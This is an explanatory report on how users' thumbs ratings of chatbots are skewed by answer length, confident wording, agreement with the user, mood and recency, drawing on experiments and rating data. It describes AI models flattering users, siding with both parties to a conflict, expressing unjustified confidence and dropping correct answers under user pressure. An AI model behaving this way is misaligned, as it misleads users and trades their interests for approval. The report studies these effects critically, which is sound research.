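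A thumbs model that favours long answers also doesn't necessarily produce a long-winded chatbot. Nie and colleagues found that their thumbs models favoured verbose responses, but the average reply from Meta's AI characters stayed at roughly 50 to 65 tokens across the 15 versions. The team limited the influence of those models, tracked reply length and penalised very long responses during reinforcement learning.

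### Controlling for length

A company can easily check for a length preference at several points. Nie and colleagues compare the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in their preference data, then of accepted and rejected replies when they build the training set. They also measure the length of the chatbot's replies after each stage of training to see where a change began.

*BiasReducer* (2026) offers a harder test, using pairs of answers from LMArena in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that always picks the longer answer would get every pair wrong, but one that always picks the shorter answer would get every pair right, so the test is useful only alongside a check on ordinary pairs.

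To keep a reward model from learning a preference for longer answers, Nie and colleagues filter their annotators' comparisons by length difference before training. If the two answers in each remaining pair are about equally long, length can't explain the annotator's choice. However, filtering also leaves fewer training examples in which the shorter answer lost because it left out something important.

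A company can't filter unpaired thumbs ratings this way. It could instead balance the training data so that long and short responses to similar requests have the same share of thumbs-ups. That would remove some of the penalty on clarifying questions, but also the evidence that many short answers fail because they are incomplete.

Adding length to a regression, as LMArena does, keeps all the data but has a similar weakness. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Adjusting for length with LMArena's 2024 estimate lowers A's share to about 54%. That is the fairer measure of A's quality if the extra words are padding, but it understates A's quality if they are steps the user needed. The votes and lengths could be identical in both cases, so the regression can't distinguish them. LMArena has nevertheless shown the adjusted ranking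 by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjustment brings compar:IA's ranking closer to independent tests of ability. They could match 38 models to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after they controlled for formatting, and 0.64 after they also controlled for length and language. These differences are uncertain, and the last step adjusts for more than length, but there is no sign here that the adjusted ranking tracks ability better. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side, and say that separating bias from quality would require an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed. That is harder to do for length than for bold text, because adding words to an answer usually changes what it says.

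## Why ratings can favour confident answers

Users can rate an answer as soon as it appears, but checking whether it is right may take an afternoon of debugging or a visit to a doctor. Many ratings therefore reflect how right the answer sounds. Confident wording makes both right and wrong answers sound more convincing, so a chatbot trained on these ratings may learn to express less doubt than it should.

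A confident answer shows no doubt about its conclusion, while a hedged one includes a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or "this may be out of date".

### The verification problem

Suppose a chatbot gets a certain kind of question right 60% of the time, and can word its answers confidently or hedge them. The share of users who approve depends on whether they check (the numbers are hypothetical):

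| User | Approves a confident answer | Approves a hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check | 90% | 60% |
| Checks, and the answer is right | 95% | 80% |
| Checks, and the answer is wrong | 5% | 50% |

Users who check approve 59% of the confident answers (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5%) and 68% of the hedged ones (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%), so hedging does better with them. But if only 20% of users check, the overall approval rates are

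$$\text{confident: } 0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 59\% \approx 84\%$$

$$\text{hedged: } 0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 68\% \approx 62\%$$

Confident answers rate 30 points higher than hedged ones among users who don't check them, and 9 points lower among users who do. Hedged answers therefore rate higher overall only if more than 30/39 of users check, or about 77%.

Worse answers lower this threshold only slightly. If the chatbot were right only 30% of the time, users who check would approve 32% of confident answers and 59% of hedged ones. Even then, 53% of all users would have to check before hedged answers got a higher overall approval rate than confident ones.

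The share of users who check an answer before rating it must vary widely by task. A programmer can run the code, while someone who asks about the causes of a war will probably just read the answer. Confidence should therefore distort ratings less in coding than in history or medicine. Checking can also fail, for example when the answer repeats a mistake the user already believes.

The calculation assumes that all users are equally likely to rate. In practice, someone who catches a confident error may be annoyed enough to press thumbs-down, even though most users don't rate at all. This would reduce the bias, but if 20% of users check, those who catch an error and disapprove would have to rate about 18 times as often as everyone else to bring the confident chatbot's positivity rate down to the hedged one's.

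### How wording changes trust

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how wording affects trust when the answer stays the same. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In the main experiments, 179 people saw responses in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none.

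Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers more with each step up in expressed certainty, for all three models tested. People also trusted answers with longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, which is no real difference.

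Participants scored about 59% to 60% with the models' ordinary explanations, while the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers scored 75% to 78%. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were unreliable, but their ordinary wording didn't include it.

Participants could do little to check the model's answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The results therefore apply to users who can't verify an answer. But the experiments measured whether people believed an answer was correct, and someone may believe an answer without liking it enough to give it a thumbs-up.

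Answers can gain this trust without claiming certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people the openings of answers to obscure questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on answers with openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on those with plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. A chatbot that leaves out expressions of doubt will therefore sound confident.

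The form of the hedge matters too. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues on search answers. First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but") made users' own answers more accurate, but also made users less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it. If ratings follow confidence, users would give lower ratings to answers with these hedges, even though the hedges helped them. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on confidence or willingness to act, and neither kind changed how honest or competent the system seemed.

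Showing uncertainty in some other way may not reduce people's confidence in a model's answers. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people used a language model that either didn't display its uncertainty or displayed it at one of three levels of detail. Confidence in the model's answers didn't differ significantly between the four groups, but two of the displays made people less confident in their own answers.

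### Errors that raters miss

Confident wording can also stop people from noticing mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, then asked paid raters to mark factual errors. The researchers carefully checked some of the answers themselves for comparison. The figures leave out answers in which the model refused to respond:

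| Style | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most there. The researchers paid the raters and instructed them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Ordinary chatbot users are neither paid nor told to check facts, so they may well miss more errors. The researchers' own figures are rough because they come from at most about 60 answers per style. The cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

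Ratings of overall quality, which came from a separate group, correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68), but some of that correlation reflects real differences in quality. The cautious instruction told models to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, and some gave worse answers as a result. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about it and described how to make ordinary gin, which deserves a low rating.

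### Preference data and public votes

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same tendency in public datasets in which annotators chose between two texts. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.9% versus 2.7%). Annotators therefore tended to prefer plain statements to both hedged and emphatic ones.

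A reward model trained on these collections showed the same tendency, with average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. These gaps are large given how slight the tendency was in the data, which suggests that training may have exaggerated it. However, Zhou and colleagues scored only openings such as "I think it's", without answers, and the gaps might be smaller for complete answers.

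The penalty is smaller in more recent votes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed about 115,000 English-language comparisons made on LMArena in 2024 and 2025. One language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and another labelled its style. With accuracy, length, formatting and chatbot held fixed, tentative hedging lowered an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even vote from 50% to about 47.5%. A drop in accuracy from 10 to 9 lowered it slightly more.

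The estimates imply that roughly 37% of voters prefer answers with tentative hedging. Voters also favoured accurate answers, and one that scored 7 for accuracy would win 73% of votes against an otherwise identical one that scored 3.

This is good evidence against the idea that people always punish doubt. But the analysis estimates an average penalty for hedging, and doesn't report whether voters treat a hedge on a wrong answer differently from a hedge on a right one. LMArena's voters also see two answers side by side, so if the answers contradict each other, the voter knows at least one is wrong. Someone giving a thumbs rating sees one answer without that warning, so confident wrong answers may do better in thumbs ratings than in these votes.

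### Declining to answer

A chatbot that lacks an answer can also decline to give one, and users seem to dislike this far more than hedging. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated 18 responses each. Some answers were right and some wrong, and most participants also saw two or four refusals.

On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction averaged roughly 3.8 for right answers and 3.0 for wrong ones, but only 1.2 for refusals without an explanation. People rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, but were still more satisfied with a doubtful answer than with a refusal. Adding a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four.

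A chatbot that declined only when it would have been wrong would therefore reduce users' satisfaction each time it declined. Its other answers wouldn't make up for this, because participants didn't judge a system's other answers to be more accurate when it sometimes refused. Yet their overall opinion of the system was about the same with or without refusals. A thumbs rating applies to a single response, so it would reflect the full drop in satisfaction, while a survey about the chatbot as a whole might show no drop. The refusals in this experiment offered no help, and a partial answer with a warning would probably satisfy users more.

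### Evidence from real reactions

Few public measurements exist of how confidence affects real thumbs ratings. The closest evidence is that Meta's heart model is weak at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues read messages that had received hearts and found that some were factual answers that users perceived as correct.

The verification problem would produce this weakness. If users give hearts both to true answers and to false ones that look true, all of them get a label of 1, and training doesn't teach the model to tell them apart. But there are other possible explanations. Many of the hearts come from companionship chats, which may contain few facts to get wrong. Han and colleagues also built the model from Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model that may not have learned enough facts to detect errors. They gave no figure for the weakness and didn't measure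 confidence.

The heart model's low scores for some valid refusals may also have affected the chatbot that Han and colleagues trained with it. The share of unsafe responses on their safety test rose from 11.4% to 12.8% with a moderate weight on hearts and 12.7% with a heavy one, despite a separate reward for safety. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 14.9% to 13.8% with the moderate weight and 14.6% with the heavy one. Both changes fit a reward that discourages refusing, but they are small, and neither was larger with the heavy weight.

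The annotator studies apply only partly to thumbs ratings. They show convincingly that wording can change what people believe about an answer they can't check, and many chatbot users can't check the answers they get. But a user, unlike an annotator, can sometimes try the advice before rating it. Users may also be indifferent to a hedged answer rather than annoyed by it, and so leave it unrated. Hedged answers would then be at a disadvantage mainly where a company counts unrated answers as 0.

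Researchers could test some of this directly by comparing the thumbs-ups for hedged and confident answers of similar accuracy. Termignon and colleagues have published conversations from compar:IA that could be used for this, along with visitors' reactions to individual messages.

### Justified confidence and useless hedging

One reasonable objection is that a preference for confident answers is not a bias at all. People ask questions because they want answers, and a chatbot that can reliably answer a question, such as how long to boil an egg, should do so plainly. If it attaches "I may be wrong" to everything, the phrase doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Ratings that discourage this kind of hedging improve the chatbot.

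The objection holds for answers that are very likely to be correct. In the worked example, once an answer has more than a 75% chance of being right, the confident version gets more approval even if every user checks. Confidence becomes overconfidence only when it exceeds the answer's chance of being right.

Suppose the chatbot's 60% accuracy is an average over two equally common groups of questions. It gets 90% of the easy ones right and 30% of the hard ones, and it can tell them apart. With the same approval rates as before, three ways of wording its answers give these results:

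| Wording | Approval if 20% of users check | Approval if all users check |
|---|---|---|
| Always confident | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| Confident on easy questions, hedged on hard ones | 74.5% | 72.5% |
| Always hedged | 61.6% | 68.0% |

If all raters checked the answers, the chatbot that hedges only on hard questions would get the best ratings. When only 20% check, it still correctly ranks above the chatbot that always hedges, but wrongly ranks below the one that never hedges. Relying on ratings can therefore remove useless hedging and then useful hedging too.

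Needless hedging and overconfidence both harm users. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game, deciding each time whether to rely on an AI's answer and then learning whether they had chosen correctly. When some of the early answers were right but hedged, players chose correctly in only 66% of the early rounds, but in 98% of the later ones, once the wording matched the accuracy. When some of the early answers were confident but wrong, players chose correctly in 76% of the early rounds but only 86% of the later ones. Needless hedging therefore led to more wrong choices early on, while overconfidence left players worse at judging later answers. Each version of the game had only about 25 players, so the exact figures are uncertain.

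Wording that matches accuracy helps people judge answers. When Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the judgements in which the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Users may also like such answers more, since *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to greater trust and satisfaction than low or excessive confidence did.

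A single thumbs rating doesn't show whether a chatbot's confidence was justified. A thumbs-up for a lucky guess looks the same as one for an answer the chatbot had good grounds to give. To find out how often the chatbot is right when it says it is sure, a company has to compare many answers with the facts or ask users again once they know the outcome.

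## Ratings of agreement and flattery

People judge an answer partly by whether it matches what they already think. If someone asks whether they were right to walk out of a family dinner, an answer that takes their side will seem perceptive and be pleasant to read. Either quality can earn it a thumbs-up, whether or not walking out was reasonable. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

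Raters' preference for agreement differs from their preference for confident answers. Confident wording makes an answer more convincing to almost anyone who can't check it, while agreement pleases only people who already hold the view. A chatbot can agree tentatively ("It's hard to judge from outside, but it sounds as though you did your best") or contradict someone with complete certainty. Checking the answer also does less to reduce the preference for agreement, because someone who asks whether they treated a friend fairly may have only their own opinion to check it against.

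A chatbot can please both people in a conflict by siding with each of them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing one conflict from its two sides. With no special instructions, the model told both people that they weren't in the wrong in 25% of the pairs. When instructed to put agreement first, it did so in 63%. If both people then pressed thumbs-up, the ratings would record two good answers, although at least one person had probably heard the wrong verdict.

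### The Claude ratings

The best evidence from real thumbs ratings comes from the Claude data in *Who's in Charge?*, where 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-ups. Sharma and colleagues looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They measured the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next.

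| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude replies "CONFIRMED" to a user who takes technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy |
| Value judgement distortion | Claude calls a user's partner "toxic" and declares that the user must leave |
| Action distortion | Claude writes romantic messages, which the user sends word for word |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. In a validation test, more than 95% of Opus's labels were within one level of a human's label. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it would accept a mild case labelled moderate, which is enough to include the case in the analysis of ratings.

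Sharma and colleagues compared the positivity rate of the moderate and severe cases with the 79.8% baseline. They did the same for conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| Kind | Positivity rate where there was potential | Positivity rate where there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Above baseline | Above baseline |
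| Value judgement distortion | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action distortion | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Because the baseline is so high, ratings can exceed it by at most about 20 percentage points. Even so, if users had noticed and disliked these conversations, the ratings should have been below average, but they were not.

The way the classifier found cases could produce much of the pattern in the last column, which looks like people changing their minds about the advice once they act on it. The classifier often recognised a distorted action by the user's regret, in phrases such as "you made me do stupid things", and someone who writes that is likely to press thumbs-down. It recognised a distorted belief partly by statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from people who are pleased. The column therefore doesn't show how people in general rate advice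 after following it, and many of those who regret it will never return to the conversation to say so.

### Other reasons for the high ratings

The Claude result doesn't establish that users gave higher ratings because Claude agreed with them, since disempowerment potential covers more than agreement. Uncritical validation was the most common route to reality distortion, but action distortion mostly involved Claude writing complete scripts or making decisions, which it can do without agreeing with the user.

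The topics of these conversations could instead explain their ratings, since they are concentrated in areas such as relationships and health, where users might rate all answers generously. But Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across every topic area, so topic is unlikely to be the full explanation. Timing may also contribute, because both flagged conversations and positive ratings became more common over the period.

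The type of user is harder to rule out as an explanation. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 rated conversations about relationships come from people who are strongly attached to Claude and give a thumbs-up 95% of the time. Everyone else does so 80% of the time, and neither group's ratings depend on what Claude tells them. If the classifier flags half of the attached users' conversations and 5% of the others, the flagged conversations will have a positivity rate of 88%, compared with 82% overall, even though nobody rated an answer higher for agreeing with them.

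This worry is realistic because Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential where users showed signs of attachment. Comparing each person's ratings across several conversations would help test it, but Anthropic removes the link between ratings and user IDs. The severe cases also often lasted dozens of exchanges. Users who disliked Claude's answers would probably have left earlier, so those who stayed to rate the conversation would tend to be satisfied.

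Some of these answers may have been more helpful. Someone who asks for a draft of a difficult message and gets a good one has reason to press thumbs-up, even if writing it themselves would have been better for them.

### Experiments with random assignment

Randomly assigning people to an agreeable or a critical chatbot rules out topic and type of user as explanations for differences in ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three such experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026).

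They first measured how often 11 language models took the user's side. Four were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Across 11,587 prompts, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one example, in which a visitor had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

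In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or a critical chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rating of response quality |
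|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants rated the agreeable replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to go back to the same source with similar questions. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones.

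The first experiment also tested whether friendliness affected the ratings. Cheng and colleagues wrote both the agreeable and the critical replies in two styles, one warm and informal and the other machine-like. Style had no significant effect on the quality ratings, so warmth is unlikely to explain why the agreeable replies were rated higher.

In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict is independent evidence that the agreeable reply was worse. The live chats had no such check, and some participants may have been in the right. The critical replies also expressed disapproval of what people had done, and Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Their results show that people preferred agreement to criticism, but this may be more because they disliked the criticism than because they liked the agreement.

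*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. Both had the same instructions on tone and formatting. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the agreeable chatbot higher for understanding and for recognising their strengths, but ratings for practical advice and new perspectives were nearly the same.

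In a separate experiment, 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, more often because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to than because its advice was good. People can evidently tell comfort from useful advice when researchers ask about each separately, but a thumbs-up combines the two in a single rating.

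All of these experiments asked every participant for a rating, so the results aren't skewed by who chooses to give one. For the same reason, they don't show how much agreement changes thumbs ratings in ordinary use, where rating is optional. The effect could be larger there if criticism provokes people to press thumbs-down, or smaller if people who feel reassured close the window without rating.

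### When flattery stops working

More flattery doesn't always raise ratings. In one experiment, Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two had instructions to be more agreeable, and one had no special instructions.

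The accuracy-first version did worst, averaging 3.76 for satisfaction on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. People also found it less respectful and less trustworthy. But neither of the extra-agreeable versions scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. It also couldn't show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the accuracy-first version expressed it.

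The ordinary version was already quite agreeable. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the correct answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most agreeable version 9%. The ratings from the policy discussions suggest that a company choosing between the accuracy-first and ordinary versions by user satisfaction would release the ordinary one, which was less reliable. They don't show that people would prefer a chatbot that abandons correct answers, because participants didn't see these failures.

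A larger experiment found that people slightly disliked extra flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions about things like investments and charitable giving. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or neither. The share of arguments supporting the user's leaning was 62% for the ordinary chatbot and 77% for the more sycophantic one. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. These differences are tiny, but they go against the idea that people always want more agreement.

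The ordinary chatbot also brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, even though it tended to support each person's view. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the information that comes with it. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on the gap between the two sides, so people don't seem to discount flattery fully when there is more of it than usual.

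Some users notice sycophancy and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 9% raised serious concerns, such as the validation of harmful thoughts, and about 1% reported that they could no longer trust its feedback. Other users valued the same behaviour as emotional support. But people who discuss sycophancy are more alert to it than most. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

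These findings are compatible if people rate a chatbot lower for criticising or contradicting them, but don't rate it higher for being more agreeable than current chatbots. The main risk of using the ratings would then be discouraging justified disagreement. A user whose business plan won't work may give a thumbs-down to an answer that says so, even if they would also find extravagant praise suspicious.

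### Short-term approval and long-term interest

The consequences of personal advice may not appear until weeks after any thumbs rating. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, randomly assigning each to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

After each session, people with the agreeable chatbot found the conversation more helpful and felt better than those with the neutral one. They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent about as much time with other people. The researchers' analysis suggests that friends and family seemed less satisfying because the chatbot made people feel almost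 as understood.

The drop in social satisfaction is small, and the measure was exploratory, so the result needs replication. Still, it is a concrete case where a company would collect good ratings after every session and miss a harm elsewhere in users' lives.

Sharma and colleagues consider two possible reasons why users rate disempowering conversations highly. Users may be short-sighted, in which case they would change their minds if they saw the consequences. The ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer, in which case users would still be glad that someone else had decided. Deferring isn't harmful in itself, since people reasonably rely on doctors and other experts. Sharma and colleagues count it as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions at odds with the person's values.

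One of their test conversations shows how hard this is to judge. A tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due that afternoon asks the chatbot to decide what they should do. One reply tells them to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives similar advice but hands the decision back. The grader, Claude Opus 4.5, classed the first reply as disempowering, but a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers scored it at 0.84 and the second at −0.14. Many people in that position would also prefer the first reply.

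This conversation was one of 360 that the researchers generated to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the reward model picked the best from samples of increasing size. If it favoured disempowering replies, it should have picked them more often as the samples grew. Their share of its picks barely changed, so the reward model neither strongly encouraged these replies nor reliably filtered them out. It also favoured them less than the thumbs ratings would suggest. However, the grader was inconsistent and sometimes graded nearly identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "you know best".

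## Mood and the end of the conversation

A programmer spends twenty minutes with a chatbot on a bug, and the fifth answer fixes it. The programmer types "works now, thanks", the chatbot replies "You're welcome! Happy coding!", and the programmer gives that reply a thumbs-up. The company's data records a rating for that reply but none for the answer that fixed the bug.

The programmer may have been in a good mood before the conversation started, or the earlier answers may have put them in one. They may also rate every chat as they leave it, whatever the last message is. In each case, the label is attached to the last response even though something else caused it, and a thumbs model trained on many such labels can learn to score pleasantries highly.

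### The mood a user brings

The clearest evidence on mood comes from the Alexa Prize, a competition that Amazon launched in 2016. University teams built "socialbots" for casual spoken conversation, and Alexa asked users for an optional rating from 1 to 5 at the end. The results show how people rate, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a current product, because the socialbots relied heavily on hand-written scripts and were far weaker than current chatbots.

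Carnegie Mellon's 2018 entry opened by asking users how they were doing. Larionov, Kaden and colleagues (2018), in *Tartan*, report that users in a great mood rated conversations more than 1.4 points higher, on average, than unhappy users did, a gap of over a third of the rating scale's range. Great moods were about seven times as common as unhappy ones.

Users described their mood before the socialbot had much chance to please or annoy them, so the gap is unlikely to be only a reaction to good and bad conversations. But it may partly reflect quality, since film trivia could suit a cheerful person and annoy a miserable one. Larionov and colleagues expect the ideal conversation to be substantially different for an unhappy user.

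Temperament may also affect ratings. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) found that more agreeable people gave a conversational agent higher ratings. Agreeableness is a stable trait rather than a mood, but agreeable people may also be more likely to answer "great" when a machine asks how they are.

In *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (Kim, Levy and Liu, 2020), annotators listened to 952 Alexa Prize conversations and scored how positive the user sounded in each utterance. The average score had a correlation of 0.26 with the user's final rating. This is weaker evidence about the mood people bring to the conversation, because something the socialbot just said may have made the user sound happy.

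The annotators also guessed each user's rating after hearing the whole conversation, but their guesses correlated only weakly with the real ratings (0.22). The correlation could be weak because ratings depended on something outside the conversation, such as mood, but differences in taste or careless rating would have the same effect.

Mood probably affects thumbs ratings less than it affected these scores. Alexa asked users how they felt about speaking with the socialbot again, which encourages them to answer about their feelings in a way that a thumbs-up button under an answer about tax doesn't.

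Mood becomes a bias, rather than noise that averages out, when people in different moods get different kinds of response. Suppose half of a chatbot's rated responses go to cheerful users, who give 90% of them a thumbs-up, and half go to gloomy users, who give 60% a thumbs-up. Neither group cares about jokes. The chatbot jokes in 50% of its responses to cheerful users and in 10% of its responses to gloomy ones:

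| Response | Share of rated responses | Positivity rate |
|---|---|---|
| With a joke | 30% | 85% |
| Without a joke | 70% | 71% |

Jokes appear to raise the positivity rate by 14 percentage points, although they have no effect on anyone's rating. A thumbs model also takes the conversation as input, so it could in principle learn that the user's cheerfulness explains the ratings. But it would need examples of gloomy users receiving jokes, which make up only 5% of the data. If the user's mood doesn't show in the text, the model can't distinguish the effect of mood from the effect of jokes.

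An A/B test avoids this problem, because both versions get roughly the same mix of cheerful and gloomy users.

### What people remember of a conversation

The recency effect is people's tendency to give the latest part of an experience extra weight when they judge the whole. In a study by Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, paid workers chatted with one of four chatbots, with six messages on each side. The workers judged each of the chatbot's messages as it arrived and gave an overall rating from 1 to 5 at the end. When the researchers used the six judgements to predict the overall rating, later messages generally had more weight. Each chatbot received only about 70 overall ratings, so the weight of any single message is uncertain, but the general pattern fits a recency effect.

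Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, found something similar in 40 conversations about films. Five annotators judged each conversation, and a successful recommendation in the final turn affected their overall impression more than the preceding turns did. One annotator explained a rating by saying that the system "finally recommends a good movie at the very end". The annotators were reading other people's conversations, so the effect doesn't depend on having taken part.

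Web search shows the same pattern. According to *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction*, people's satisfaction with a whole search session correlated most strongly with the last query. The study also found that satisfaction with one query depended on the other queries in the session. This second result is closer to a thumbs rating because it concerns a single step.

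The peak-end rule adds the most intense moment. It holds that people judge a past experience mainly by its peak and its end, and give little weight to its average or its length. In its simplest form,

$$\text{remembered quality} \approx \frac{\text{peak} + \text{end}}{2}$$

Suppose a user's enjoyment of four responses, on a scale from 0 to 10, runs as follows:

| Conversation | Four responses | Average | Peak-end score |
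|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven, with a good ending | 9, 3, 4, 8 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Steady | 7, 7, 7, 6 | 6.75 | 6.5 |

The steady conversation was better on average, but the peak-end rule predicts that the user will remember the uneven one more fondly. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), found that the peak-end effect was large and robust, and stronger than the effects of an experience's beginning or duration. Evidence from search only partly fits the rule. Satisfaction with a single query correlated with both the average and the maximum usefulness of the results people opened, so the best result mattered, but not clearly more than the rest.

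The recency effect can partly help a thumbs model, because if users judge mainly by the latest response, a thumbs-up on that response describes it fairly well. The effect causes more trouble when a company treats the rating as a judgment of the whole conversation. If a chatbot gave bad medical advice early on and a kind, sensible answer at the end, the user could give a thumbs-up for the last answer and seem to have approved of the advice too.

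A single rating is harder to interpret when the conversation is long. Fang (2019), in *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*, analysed 68,453 rated conversations with the socialbot that won the first Alexa Prize. The conversations averaged about 22 user turns and 8 topics, but each had only one rating. Fang points out that a conversation can contain both good and bad segments, so the rating doesn't apply equally to all of them. A statistical model that used many kinds of user and socialbot behaviour explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings.

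A pleasant ending may itself raise the rating. Conversations with the Carnegie Mellon socialbot stopped at once if Amazon's software recognised that the user wanted to leave. If the software missed this but the team's own script caught it, the socialbot asked whether the user wanted to stop and then exchanged pleasantries. Larionov and colleagues found that conversations with this scripted goodbye got 11% higher ratings, which they attribute to the positive final impression.

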